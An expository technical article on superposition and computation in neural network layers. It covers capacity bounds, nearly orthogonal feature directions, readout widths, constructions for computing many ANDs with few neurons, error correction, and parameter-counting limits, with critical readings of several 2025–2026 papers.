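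These numbers assume threshold gates and weights of unlimited precision, and a real MLP has neither. Baldi and Vershynin found that a single ReLU neuron still has a capacity close to n², and they conjecture that networks of ReLU neurons behave similarly. The precision of the weights matters far more. To reach 16.7 million bits, a gate with 4,096 inputs would need more than 4,000 bits per weight. With 16-bit weights it has at most 2^65,552 possible settings, so its capacity is no more than 65,552 bits, about 250 times less. If every weight must be +1 or −1, the capacity is exactly n bits, one for each weight.

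### When only sparse inputs matter

In all of these counts, two functions are different if they differ on even one of the 2ⁿ inputs. If at most k features are active together, most of those inputs never occur, and functions that differ only on the missing inputs count as the same. With two features and k = 1, the input 11 never occurs. A gate can produce all 8 labellings of the other three inputs, so its capacity falls from 3.8 bits to 3. One of these labellings is XOR, which a gate cannot compute on all four inputs but can on these three, where it agrees with OR.

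For any set of S permitted inputs and a gate that reads at least four numbers, Baldi and Vershynin give the upper bound

1 + n log₂(eS/n)

where e ≈ 2.718. Suppose there are m = 1,000 features, each with its own input to the gate, and at most k = 5 of them are active. This allows about 8.3 trillion inputs instead of 2^1,000, and the bound is about 34,000 bits instead of nearly a million. The capacity can't fall below 1,001 bits, because the gate can still give independent answers to the 1,000 inputs with a single active feature and to the input with none.

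The bound doesn't require the gate's inputs to be bits, so it also covers features in superposition. If a layer packs the same 1,000 features into 100 dimensions, each gate has 100 weights and a capacity of at most about 3,800 bits. The gate can still respond to many features, but its small number of weights limits which combinations of them it can detect.

### What a single trained layer does

In a trained layer, the weights are fixed and only the input varies. Each input turns some neurons on and leaves the others off, and researchers call this combination an activation pattern. The number of patterns is another common measure of how complex a network is.

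We can count patterns with the same geometry by fixing the weights and varying the input. Each of the layer's d neurons switches on or off at a hyperplane in the n-dimensional space of inputs, which may now be any real numbers. As Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, explain, d hyperplanes in general position cut the space into exactly

C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, n)

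regions, with one pattern each. Three neurons that read two numbers correspond to three lines in a plane, which make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, so one of the eight conceivable patterns never occurs. Within a region, a ReLU layer is a linear function, because the neurons that are on pass their sums through unchanged and the others output zero. For this reason the literature often speaks of linear regions, although neighbouring activation regions can occasionally share the same linear function.

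A single layer with random weights reaches this count. Deeper networks could in principle have far more regions. For example, in a small network with a two-dimensional input and three layers of 32 neurons, each layer can cut every existing region into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces, so the network can have at most 529³, or about 148 million, regions.

Hanin and Rolnick found that networks of this size have far fewer regions than that. Their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for a randomly initialised network with 96 neurons, roughly what a single layer of 96 neurons would have. They then trained the network to memorise random labels for random points, a task that more regions should make easier. The number of regions rose only by a small factor, and changing the learning rate or the size of the initial weights made little difference. Their explanation is that a deep network gets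 many regions only if a typical neuron switches on and off many times as the input moves along a line, which requires large or carefully coordinated weights that ordinary training seems unlikely to produce. The experiments used small fully connected networks and counted regions only along lines and planes, so they are weak evidence about transformers.

### Patterns, functions and features

We couldn't work out how many features a layer has even from an exact count of its patterns. A pattern is a state of the whole layer, while a feature is a property that holds in only some states. Suppose a layer computes the AND and the OR of two bits. It has three patterns: both gates off, only OR on, and both on. Three patterns allow 2³ = 8 different yes-or-no properties, including XOR, which holds only in the second pattern. In general, P patterns allow 2^P such properties, but as few as log₂ P independent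 features can produce P patterns. For example, ten features that vary freely give 1,024 patterns. For an MLP with 16,384 neurons that reads 4,096 dimensions, the formula for a single layer gives a maximum number of patterns with about 4,000 digits, which is far too large to be a plausible count of its features.

The size of the repertoire is no better as a feature count, since the two-gate layer computes only one of its 196 possible pairs of functions at a time. But its base-2 logarithm, the layer's capacity in bits, limits how many different tasks the layer can be set to perform. A layer that can be set to perform any one of M different tasks needs at least M functions in its repertoire, and so a capacity of at least log₂ M bits. The two-gate layer has a capacity of 7.6 bits, so it can't be set to perform every task in a collection of 256, which would require 8 bits. Adler and Shavit's lower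 bound for ANDs relies on the same kind of limit.

The budget also limits how long a description of a layer has to be. If we number all the functions in the repertoire, we can name the one a trained layer computes in at most its capacity, rounded up to a whole number of bits. In any language, more than half of the functions need a description that is at most about one bit shorter than the capacity, because there are too few shorter descriptions to cover them. A complete account of a trained layer can be much shorter only if training picks out unusually simple functions, or if the account covers only some of the inputs.

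## How many features can a layer store and read back?

A layer can compute with a feature only if the feature's value can be recovered from the vector the layer receives. Storing features this way takes much less width than computing new ones, so a layer of a given width can store far more features than it can compute. If the layer's vector is a sum of feature directions, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane, the number of features m that it can store depends on the width d, the number k of features active at once, and the kind of readout.

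### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The usual reference is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. It states that, for any ε between 0 and 1, a linear map can take any N points from a space of any dimension into d = O(log N/ε²) dimensions while changing the squared distance between each pair by at most a fraction ε.

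To apply the lemma to m features, we represent them as perpendicular unit vectors in m dimensions and include the origin as an extra point. After the map, each vector's squared length is within ε of 1, and the squared distance between any two mapped vectors u and v is within 2ε of 2. Since u·v = (|u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²)/2, their inner product is at most 2ε in size. We call the size of the inner product of two unit directions their overlap.

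Random directions have small overlaps, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show with a short proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. A coin flip sets each entry of each direction to +1/√d or −1/√d. The inner product of two directions is then the average of d random signs, and its absolute value exceeds μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs among m directions, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). If m is at most e^(dμ²/4), this chance is below 1, so some set of m directions must have all its overlaps within μ. Doubling the width squares this bound on m, so for overlaps of at most 0.1 the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions at width 4,096 and about 784 million at width 8,192.

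The forum post *how much superposition is there* finds that ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less than 100,000 do in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2. It measures each direction's largest overlap with any other and averages this over all directions. For m directions in d dimensions, the average is roughly √(2 ln m/d), which gives 0.09 for the ten trillion and 0.17 for the 100,000. Careful placement could not improve much on random directions. Alon proved that m unit directions with overlaps below μ need at least about log m/(μ² log(1/μ)) dimensions, and random directions need at most about log(1/μ) times as many.

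Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, looked for such directions in dozens of open language models by comparing their token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. In one group, mostly wider models, the similarities between tokens cluster tightly around zero, while in the other the average similarity is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Token embeddings are easy to measure because they are fixed, but the idea that features have the same geometry is only a hypothesis.

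### Linear readouts need a width of about k²

When we read a feature back from a sum, interference from the other active features adds up, so small overlaps between pairs may not be enough. If we use the feature's own direction as the readout weights, each other active feature adds an error of at most μ, for a total of at most kμ. Overlaps of at most ε/k keep this total within ε, and the random construction achieves them with about 4k² ln m/ε² dimensions. This is Garg and colleagues' upper bound, which shows that a width of O(k² log m) is enough for linear readouts to recover every feature, to within a fixed error, on every input with at most k active features. With k fixed, the number of features can still grow exponentially with width, but doubling k quadruples the width in this bound.

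They also prove that no cleverer choice of directions and readouts does much better. The width must be at least Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)). The proof uses a matrix with a row for each feature's readout and a column for each feature's direction. Entry (i, j) is the amount that feature j adds to the readout for feature i, so the diagonal entries must be close to 1. The matrix has rank at most d, because its entries are inner products of d-dimensional vectors. If d were too small, a contradiction would follow:

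1. Alon's theorem shows that a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. In every group of m/(4k + 1) features there must therefore be two that interfere, meaning that one changes the other's readout by more than ε/k.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains a line, and by Turán's theorem such a graph has at least 2km lines.
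3. There are only m readouts, so at least one of them picks up this much interference from 2k or more features. At least k of these push it in the same direction.
4. Switch on those k features and nothing else. The readout should be 0, but it is off by more than ε.

This argument allows a feature's readout weights to differ greatly from its direction. Garg and colleagues take nearly orthogonal directions, add one large vector to all of them, and add a second large vector to all the readouts. If the two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original directions and readouts, they barely affect any readout. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, but every feature is still readable. Such arrangements need long vectors. If all directions and readouts have length close to 1, the directions must be nearly orthogonal.

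A count of nearly orthogonal directions can therefore miss readable features. Guha takes the high average similarities in the second group of models as evidence that their embeddings don't use superposition, but a large component shared by all the embeddings would produce the same averages without making any feature unreadable.

### Adding a bias and a nonlinearity

A neuron in the next layer also adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, which can help recover features in small cases. Shi and colleagues store two rare features in a single number h. One feature adds 1 to h and the other adds −1. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both features unless both are active, while the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance.

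For larger k, the required width still grows almost as k². Suppose a neuron with an increasing nonlinearity gives a positive output exactly when a feature is present. Its weighted sum must be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a cutoff on the weighted sum would work just as well. Garg and colleagues prove that cutoff readouts of boolean features also need a width of Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)). The proof is nearly the same, because k features that each add more than 1/k to a readout can together make an absent feature read as present.

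### Compressed sensing needs far less

Classical compressed sensing, which Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho developed in 2006, recovers all the features together instead of one at a time. It picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the lists that would produce the observed vector. With suitable directions, this exactly recovers every input with at most k active features, and a width of O(k log(m/k)) is enough.

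The width can be this small because two inputs with k active features each differ in at most 2k features, so they produce different vectors as long as no combination of 2k directions cancels out. For any given group of 2k random directions, the chance of coming close to cancelling falls exponentially with d. The logarithm of the number of groups is roughly 2k log(m/k), so with a width proportional to k log(m/k), it is likely that none of them comes close to cancelling. A somewhat stronger version of this condition guarantees that the smallest sum belongs to the right list.

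A transformer layer can't easily read features this way, because finding the smallest sum is an optimisation over all m features. That normally takes many steps, while a neuron applies one weighted sum and one nonlinearity. Several layers together might approximate the optimisation, but Garg and colleagues leave open how much even a two-layer readout could gain.

### A million features

The table below gives the widths for m = 1,000,000 features. The first three rows use natural logarithms and set all unknown constants to one, so they show how the formulas grow but don't predict actual widths. The last row is a counting limit, based on the fact that a layer must produce a different vector for each set of k active features. There are about 2^178 such sets for k = 10 and 2^1,468 for k = 100.

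| Readout | Width | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sufficient | k² ln m | 1,382 | 138,155 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Compressed sensing, sufficient | k ln(m/k) | 115 | 921 |
| Any readout of 16-bit entries, necessary | (bits to name the set)/16 | 12 | 92 |

Guha gives 768 to 8,192 as the usual range of model widths. With ten active features, many real layers would be wide enough for linear readouts. With a hundred active features, even the necessary width is more than twice 8,192. At width 8,192, the first formula allows 24 active features and the third allows about 1,200.

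The true constants could change these figures considerably. For an error of up to 1/2, the random construction above needs 16 times the widths in the first row, or about 22,000 dimensions for k = 10 and 2.2 million for k = 100. The second number is larger than the number of dimensions needed to give each feature its own. The lower bound also requires ε to exceed √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 0.07 for k = 10 but 2.2 for k = 100. An error of 2.2 is too large for a useful readout, so the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation.

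### Most inputs are easier than the worst one

These bounds contain k² because the guarantee covers every input, including those where all the interference has the same sign. On a typical input, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the total grows like √k instead of k, and the required width grows like k log m.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves both kinds of guarantee for readouts with a bias and a ReLU. If the active features are chosen at random, the readouts can handle up to about d/log m of them. The guarantee for every input holds only up to about √d active features. In the most evenly spread arrangements, where all overlaps are equal, that limit is about √d/2, or 32 active features at width 4,096.

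*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula, with explicit constants, for the number of dimensions needed when feature directions and inputs are random. For a million features, the formula gives about 550 dimensions when k = 10 features are active at a time and 6,900 when k = 100. A layer of width 8,192 could therefore hold a million features with a hundred active at a time, and a linear readout with a cutoff would read them all correctly on most inputs. This assumes that features are active independently of how their directions overlap. Real features occur together in patterns, which could increase or reduce interference.

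Learned directions also do somewhat worse than random ones. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) analysed 40 published matrices: 16 MLP output matrices and 24 from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each, they calculated the average squared interference under the best linear readout. Random directions came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, while the learned ones were between 0.6% and 20% above it. With learned directions, it also took 4 to 40 fewer active features to make some feature impossible to recover reliably with any weighted sum and cutoff. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess reflects what the model had learned.

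In the same paper, small networks trained on the usual squared error were guaranteed to recover only one active feature at a time. When the networks were trained on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, that number rose to about ten at width 400. A network may therefore store far less than its width allows, depending on the loss used in training.

### Which features should we count?

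The same activations can often be written as sums of different sets of directions, which would give different values of m. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the problem with someone who usually sees trees beside sidewalks and coins a single word for the pair. The word shortens their descriptions, but it doesn't help when they need to describe a tree on its own.

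Their definition of atomic features starts from a dictionary of m unit directions that reproduces a model's activations exactly, using at most k directions at a time and no negative amounts. No combination of up to 2k directions may come close to cancelling. They also assume that every set of k features occurs together on some inputs, in freely varying strengths. Under these conditions, they prove that no other dictionary of this kind has the same m and k, and that any such dictionary must sometimes use at least k features at once. One with fewer than m features in total must sometimes use at least 2k. The features of the original dictionary are the atomic ones, and their number is a property of the model, not the researcher's choice.

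The theorem doesn't show that real models have atomic features, and its assumption about combinations is too strong for language because some features exclude each other. Peng and colleagues therefore tested a prediction of the theory, that larger sparse autoencoders should keep the common features found by smaller ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a close match in every larger autoencoder.

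Some of the other directions were mixtures, which the researchers call molecules. One direction in a dictionary of 4,096 features responded to the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest dictionary had separate features for these. In other cases a broad feature, such as "starts with the letter a", disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at the largest. The size of a dictionary is a poor estimate of the number of atomic features, because researchers choose it in advance and some features in a small dictionary are molecules. Average accuracy on features the researchers labelled themselves was highest for the two largest dictionaries, so the experiments give no upper limit on the number of atomic features.

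Atomic features also don't have to be readable by a single neuron. The definition only rules out cancellation among 2k directions. Compressed sensing relies on the same condition, and a layer can satisfy it at widths where linear readouts fail. Garg and colleagues point out that even if each of a million features has a linear readout, the next layer can apply only as many at once as it has neurons.

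## How can a layer compute more ANDs than it has neurons?

A layer with d neurons can compute at most d ANDs if each has its own neuron. It can compute more if ANDs share neurons, but how many more depends on how the results will be used. If the results only need to be recoverable by some readout, even a narrow layer can provide a very large number of ANDs. But if later layers have to compute with the results, errors build up, and known constructions achieve between d^1.5 and d² ANDs per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

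### All pairs of eight features from 14 neurons

Hänni and colleagues study the universal AND, the task of making the AND of every pair of m input features readable from one layer. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so its output is one less than the number of active features in its subset, or zero if none is active. The readout for a pair of features is the average output of the neurons that read both.

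Random subsets are too uneven for a small example, but carefully chosen ones show how this works. Put eight features at the corners of a cube and use 14 neurons, each of which reads four corners. Six neurons read the corners of a face, six read the corners of a rectangle that cuts the cube in half diagonally, and two read a set of four corners of which no two share an edge. Any two corners then have exactly three neurons in common, and any three corners have exactly one. If two features are active, the readout for features A and B works out as follows:

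| Active features | Outputs of the three neurons that read A and B | Average | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B, and one other | One outputs 1, two output 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two others | At most one outputs 1 | 0 or 1/3 | 0 |

A cutoff at 1/2 gives the right answer every time, so 14 neurons make 28 ANDs readable. With three active features, the readout is at least 1 if A and B are both active and at most 2/3 if they aren't, so a slightly higher cutoff still works. With four, it fails because A together with three features other than B gives a readout of 1, the same as A and B alone.

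### What random subsets cost

For large m, Hänni and colleagues let a neuron read each feature with probability p = (log m)²/√d. About dp² = (log m)⁴ neurons then read both features of any given pair, whatever the width of the layer. A wider layer helps by lowering p, so that fewer of these neurons also read some other active feature. The proof bounds the interference that remains when at most k features are active:

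| Active features in the pair | Error in the readout, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Neither | k³(log m)⁴/d |
| One or both | k²(log m)²/√d |

For a fixed k, Hänni and colleagues conclude that a width of about (log m)⁸/ε² keeps every readout within ε of the right value. This width grows far more slowly than the roughly m²/2 neurons of the naive solution. If we set the unknown constant to one, a million features require about 2.5 × 10¹⁰/ε² neurons, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ for the naive solution. The construction therefore needs about a fifth as many neurons as the naive solution at an error of 1/2, but more at an error of 0.1. Under the same assumption, it starts to need fewer neurons at about 300,000 features for an error of 1/2 and 3 million for an error of 0.1.

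Most of this width is an artefact of the proof. With k fixed, the larger of the two error terms in the table requires a width of only (log m)⁴/ε², or about 630,000 neurons for a million features and an error of 1/2. The higher power comes from the proof's last step, which rounds the error up.

A direct calculation for k = 2 shows that far fewer neurons are enough. Let each neuron read each feature with probability 0.24. If A and some third feature C are active, the readout for A AND B is the share of the neurons reading both A and B that also read C. This share is 0.24 on average, and the readout is wrong only if it reaches 1/2. In a layer of 5,000 neurons, a standard tail bound puts the chance of that below 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose the pair and the third feature, so the expected number of failures is about 0.3. Inputs in which neither A nor B is active add almost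 nothing. Since this expected number is below one, some choice of subsets has no failures, and 5,000 neurons can make all 500 billion ANDs readable with a cutoff at 1/2. By the same calculation, the number of neurons needed falls below the number of ANDs at around 50 features. Larger values of k need smaller subsets and more neurons.

### Inputs that already share dimensions

So far each feature has had its own input, which means a million inputs for a million features. A real layer receives a vector with far fewer entries, in which the features are already in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by reading each feature back with a linear readout and then applying the random subsets. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do both.

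The difficulty is that a neuron now picks up a small error from every feature in its subset, including the inactive ones. Leaving out logarithmic factors and taking k as fixed, a subset has about m/√d features, and the readout of an inactive feature is off by about 1/√d in a random direction. Such errors partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number and is about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m/d^(3/4)

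and it stays below 1 only if d is larger than about m^(2/3).

The paper's abstract gives this layer a width of Õ(m^(2/3)), which agrees with the estimate above, but its Theorem 2 gives Õ(√m). For a million features, ignoring logarithmic factors, these are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons. The published proof of Theorem 2 is a sketch that omits the error tracking, so it doesn't show how the smaller width arises. The theorem's claim still holds, because the paper's result on layers with random weights applies when m is any fixed power of d, including d². So neither √m nor m^(2/3) is a minimum for a layer whose ANDs only have to be readable. The exponent 2/3 matters more in Theorem 8, which is about deep networks.

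A small change extends the method to ANDs of more than two features. With a bias of −(r − 1), a neuron responds only when at least r of its features are active, and slightly larger subsets ensure that every group of r features shares enough neurons. One layer can then replace a whole boolean circuit, because if the circuit's gates have two inputs each and its depth is L, every output is a weighted sum of ANDs of at most 2^L features. But the layer needs a separate block of neurons for each size of AND, so its width grows exponentially with L. A circuit of depth 10 already takes 1,023 blocks, so a network has to compute deep circuits in stages to do it efficiently.

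### Stopping errors from growing

Suppose two readouts, r₁ and r₂, give the values of two features to within ε. ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) then gives their AND to within 2ε, because the two errors can add. If the error doubles in every layer, it grows from 0.01 to 0.64 in six layers.

Errors matter even when a cutoff can separate the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, because a later layer needs values close to 0 and 1. Hänni and colleagues give the example of points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is present if x₁ > 0 and the other if x₂ > 0, so a cutoff separates each of them perfectly. They state that after any MLP layer, no cutoff on a weighted sum of the outputs can separate the points with both features from the rest. They argue that a layer's output changes continuously, while points with different answers may be arbitrarily close together.

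As stated, this is wrong. Three neurons can produce

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ and is therefore positive exactly when both features are present. The argument does prove that no layer can turn these two features into an AND whose values are all close to 0 or 1. At x₁ = 0.001, a tiny amount of noise is enough to flip the answer, and a layer with features in superposition always has some noise.

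Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correction layer after each layer that computes ANDs. Each feature has its own random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a fixed random sign for each neuron in the set. The layer does three things:

1. It reads each feature from the noisy vector.
2. It adds the value it has read, with the fixed sign, to every neuron in the feature's set.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

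The rounding uses pairs of ReLUs. For example, 3 × ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 when x is at most 1/3 and 1 when x is at least 2/3. Four such steps make a staircase from −2 to 2, so rounding each value takes eight ReLUs.

Rounding removes the noise completely if each neuron's total is less than 1/3 away from the right whole number. Each neuron belongs to about m/√d sets when k is small, so the noise is again about √m/d^(3/4), which is small enough only if m is below about d^1.5. Some error remains because two active features may share a neuron, but their sets overlap in only a few places. After the correction, a readout is off by about √(k/d), apart from a logarithmic factor, however many layers came before.

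A network of width d can carry out a circuit with Õ(d^1.5) gates at each level by alternating the two kinds of layer, with two layers for each level of the circuit. At width 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, that is a million gates per level, or 100 per neuron. The AND layers compute only the pairs that the circuit uses, not all m(m − 1)/2 of them, where m is the number of gates per level. Such a circuit needs a width of Õ(m^(2/3)k²), where k is the maximum number of features active at any level. The network gives the right result on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that stay within this maximum.

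This result is less well supported than the one for a single layer. Hänni and colleagues argue in detail for the error-correction layer but only briefly sketch how to chain the layers together. As printed, the theorem for the AND layer also requires much smaller input errors than an error-correction layer produces. That is probably a misprint, since the requirement would rule out nearly every use of the theorem, but it means readers can't check the chain from the text alone.

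There is only weak evidence that trained networks correct errors in this way. Hänni and colleagues point to a finding that the output of GPT-2 small, an early language model, hardly changes when researchers shift its activations slightly. Rounding would produce this effect, but other mechanisms might too. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reverse-engineers a small trained network that resembles the random subsets described above, but leaves open whether deeper networks develop anything like error-correction layers.

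### A channel for each output

Adler and Shavit construct a layer that computes close to d² ANDs, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. The construction starts with a d × m compression matrix C, which writes each feature into about log m randomly chosen neurons, and a decompression matrix D, which estimates each feature by averaging those neurons. The estimate is about 1 for an active feature and at most on the order of 1/log m for an inactive one, because an inactive feature shares few or no neurons with the active ones.

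A layer of width d can't hold all m estimates at once. But compression and decompression are both linear, so we can multiply the matrices in advance. For example, to move every feature to a new position in the list, we would decompress with D, apply a permutation matrix P and compress again with C. The product CPD is a single d × d matrix, so the network never has to hold the full list.

For this permutation task, the noise at each neuron is about m(log m)²/d², so a width of a few times √m log m keeps it small. With a million features, two of them active, and a width of 57,000, each feature occupies about 20 neurons and each neuron serves about 350 features. Nearly all of those features add nothing to the neuron's noise, and the rest add about 1/20 each, for an average total of just under 1/4. Guaranteeing small noise at every neuron for every input would require a somewhat larger width.

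To compute ANDs, Adler and Shavit give each output its own channel, a random set of about log m′ neurons. Both inputs of the AND add 1 to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron has a bias of −1. After the ReLU, the neurons in the channel output 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, apart from noise. A second matrix then averages over each channel and compresses the m′ averages into a new code for the next layer. In full, if x is the compressed input, the next vector is

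ReLU(C′D′ × ReLU(C₀D × x − 1))

where C₀ writes the inputs into the channels, D′ averages over the channels and C′ compresses the results. Two further ReLU steps set every value up to 1/4 to exactly 0 and every value from 3/4 upwards to exactly 1.

This method works well only if each input takes part in few ANDs. Adler and Shavit call the number of outputs that depend on an input its feature influence. An input with influence t writes into t channels, or about t log m′ neurons. Two such inputs overlap by chance in about (t log m′)²/d neurons, and when both inputs are active, each of these neurons wrongly outputs 1. With t = m′^(1/4) and d = √m′ log m′, the overlap is about log m′ neurons. This is as many as in a whole channel, but the later averaging can still suppress their effect. If t is much larger, there is too much noise to remove.

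Adler and Shavit therefore call an input light if its influence is at most m′^(1/4), and heavy otherwise. With a million outputs, the boundary lies at about 32. The construction divides the ANDs into groups and gives each group separate neurons:

| Inputs of the AND | Neurons that compute it |
|---|---|
| Both light | A random channel for this output |
| Both heavy | The overlap of two random sets, one belonging to each input |
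| One light, one heavy | Part of the heavy input's random set, which the light input also writes into |

The method for two heavy inputs is essentially the universal AND of Hänni and colleagues. An input's set of neurons no longer depends on which ANDs the input is in, so the same set works for any number of them. Each set is large, about m′^(1/4) log m′ neurons, but there can't be many heavy inputs. A million ANDs have two million input slots, so at most about 63,000 inputs can fill more than 32 each.

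The mixed group is the hardest to handle. The set for an input with an influence above √m′ would include so many light inputs that their noise would hide its signal. Adler and Shavit give these inputs their own neurons in the compressed code and add a neuron that detects when two of them are active. When it detects this, it forces all the mixed outputs in this part of the layer to 0, which is correct because an AND of two heavy inputs belongs to a different group.

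Each group needs a width of about √m′ · log m′, and so does the whole layer, up to a constant factor. The abstract gives √(m′ log m′), which is smaller by a factor of √(log m′), or about 4.5 for a million outputs. But the smaller width is the paper's lower bound, and the theorems in the body all have the larger one.

Borobia and colleagues attribute the gap between d^1.5 and nearly d² to the thresholding after each stage. The codes also differ, since a feature occupies about √d neurons in the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues but only about log m in Adler and Shavit's code, where each neuron therefore picks up errors from far fewer features. At ordinary widths the gap may be small or even reversed. For a width of 10,000, with constants set to one, solving √m′ log m′ = 10,000 gives about 300,000 ANDs, while d^1.5 gives a million without its unspecified logarithmic factors.

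Each layer in Adler and Shavit's construction outputs exact zeros and ones, so any number of layers can be stacked without errors building up. The channels are chosen at random, so a draw may fail, but the designer can test the finished layer on every pair of active inputs and draw again if it does.

But this version allows only two active features, because the neuron that detects two heavy inputs would also suppress correct answers if a third feature were active. To allow more, Adler and Shavit build many copies of the layer and assign the inputs to them at random, so that every active pair has at least one copy with no other active feature. This multiplies the width by up to about k × 2ᵏ × log m.

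### Packing whole networks into one

ANDs are convenient for proofs, but a network may also need to do longer calculations on non-boolean quantities. Researchers have extended the constructions to such calculations by packing many small networks into a large one. Suppose the large network is d neurons wide, and each of T small networks is w neurons wide and has the same number of layers as the large one. At most k of the small networks are active on any input. All T together have Tw neurons per layer, which is more than d, so they have to share the large network's neurons. Each neuron in a small network is copied into several neurons of the large one, and averaging over the copies recovers its value.

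The number of small networks that fit is about

T = d²/(k²w²)

up to logarithmic factors. A layer of the large network has d² weights and a layer of a small one has w², so for a fixed k the limit is on the total number of parameters, not neurons. The constructions for ANDs lead to a similar limit, since nearly d² ANDs is nearly one AND per weight. The reason is the one behind Adler and Shavit's lower bound: the weights have to hold enough bits to specify every operation.

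The first version of this argument treated depth incorrectly, which the researchers corrected in 2025. An active small network leaks a little of its signal into the inactive ones that share its neurons. In the next layer, the inactive networks' weights pass this error on, and some of it returns to the active network as noise. There are far more inactive networks than active ones, so this soon becomes the main source of error. Without suppression, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Tw/d) in each layer. If the small networks had four times as many neurons in total as the large one, the error would double in each layer.

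The corrected construction requires each small network to output exactly zero when it is inactive and its inputs are close to zero. A neuron in the large network that serves only inactive small networks therefore stays off and blocks the noise. Any two small networks share at most one of the large network's neurons for each of their own neurons, and the construction reshuffles which neurons each small network uses in every layer so that the same networks don't keep interfering with each other. The squared error on an active network now grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

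The first computing layer has none of this noise, because the designer can choose how to place the inputs. Experiments on networks with a single computing layer therefore don't test the main difficulty.

The researchers tested the corrected construction by setting a network's weights by hand. Each small network was four neurons wide and rotated a two-dimensional vector in every layer, by a fixed angle specific to that network. The construction requires small networks to ignore small inputs, which a plain rotation doesn't do, so the researchers added an on/off signal and made the rotation depend on it. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 of these small networks, which would have needed 2,228 neurons per layer without sharing.

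The network managed a few steps. An error of 1 on the rotated vector means that the result is no better than always guessing the average. The table shows how many of the five rotations stayed below that level:

| Active small networks | Rotations before the average error reached 1 | Rotations before the worst error reached 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The theory predicted the errors well while they were small. Once the errors were large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. Extra error-correction layers might delay this, but rounding works only when the correct value comes from a fixed list, so it can restore the on/off signal but not the direction of a vector that could point anywhere.

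With one active network, the formula above would allow 62,500 of these small networks at width 1,000, over a hundred times as many as the test used. The formula describes very wide networks and leaves out constants and logarithms, which clearly matter at this size. One of the researchers puts the reliable range at Tw²/d² below about 0.004. At width 1,000 this allows 250 rotation networks, which have 1,000 neurons in total and would fit without sharing any. If the same threshold holds at width 10,000, the layer could fit 25,000 of them, with ten small-network neurons for each of its own.

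## What upper limit follows from counting parameters?

The best constructions compute nearly one AND per weight, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit prove that no design can do much better if its weights must be able to produce any ordered list of ANDs. In their proof, only the weights change from one list to another, so the weights need enough bits to give each list its own setting. This limits a layer of width d to computing about d²/log d features. The limit concerns what an architecture can be set to do, and it's much harder to apply to a single trained model.

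### One architecture for many tasks

Adler and Shavit work with what they call a parameter-driven algorithm. This is a fixed procedure T that takes a string of bits p and an input u and returns an output. It computes a family of functions if every function F in the family has a string P(F) such that

T(P(F), u) = F(u) for every permitted input u.

For a neural network, T is the architecture and P(F) is the weights. T includes everything that stays the same from task to task, including the rule for reading the outputs. T has no other restrictions and may contain attention, any nonlinear function, or even steps that no computer could carry out, so the bound on bits covers whole transformers as well as simplified layers.

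Suppose the family has 2^L different functions. Alice and Bob both know T, and they have agreed on a numbering of the functions by strings of L bits. Alice can then use the weights to send Bob any message of L bits:

1. Alice looks up the function F whose number is her message.
2. She sends Bob the weights P(F).
3. Bob runs T with these weights on every permitted input. Because the functions are all different, the outputs tell him which one is F.
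4. Bob looks up the number of F, which is Alice's message.

If the weights always take up the same number of bits, they need at least L bits to distinguish 2^L functions. If the length can vary, some functions can have shorter strings, but fewer than one in 500,000 can have strings at least 20 bits shorter than L. Adler and Shavit's theorem states that almost all functions need the full L bits, which is too strong by a few bits when the length varies.

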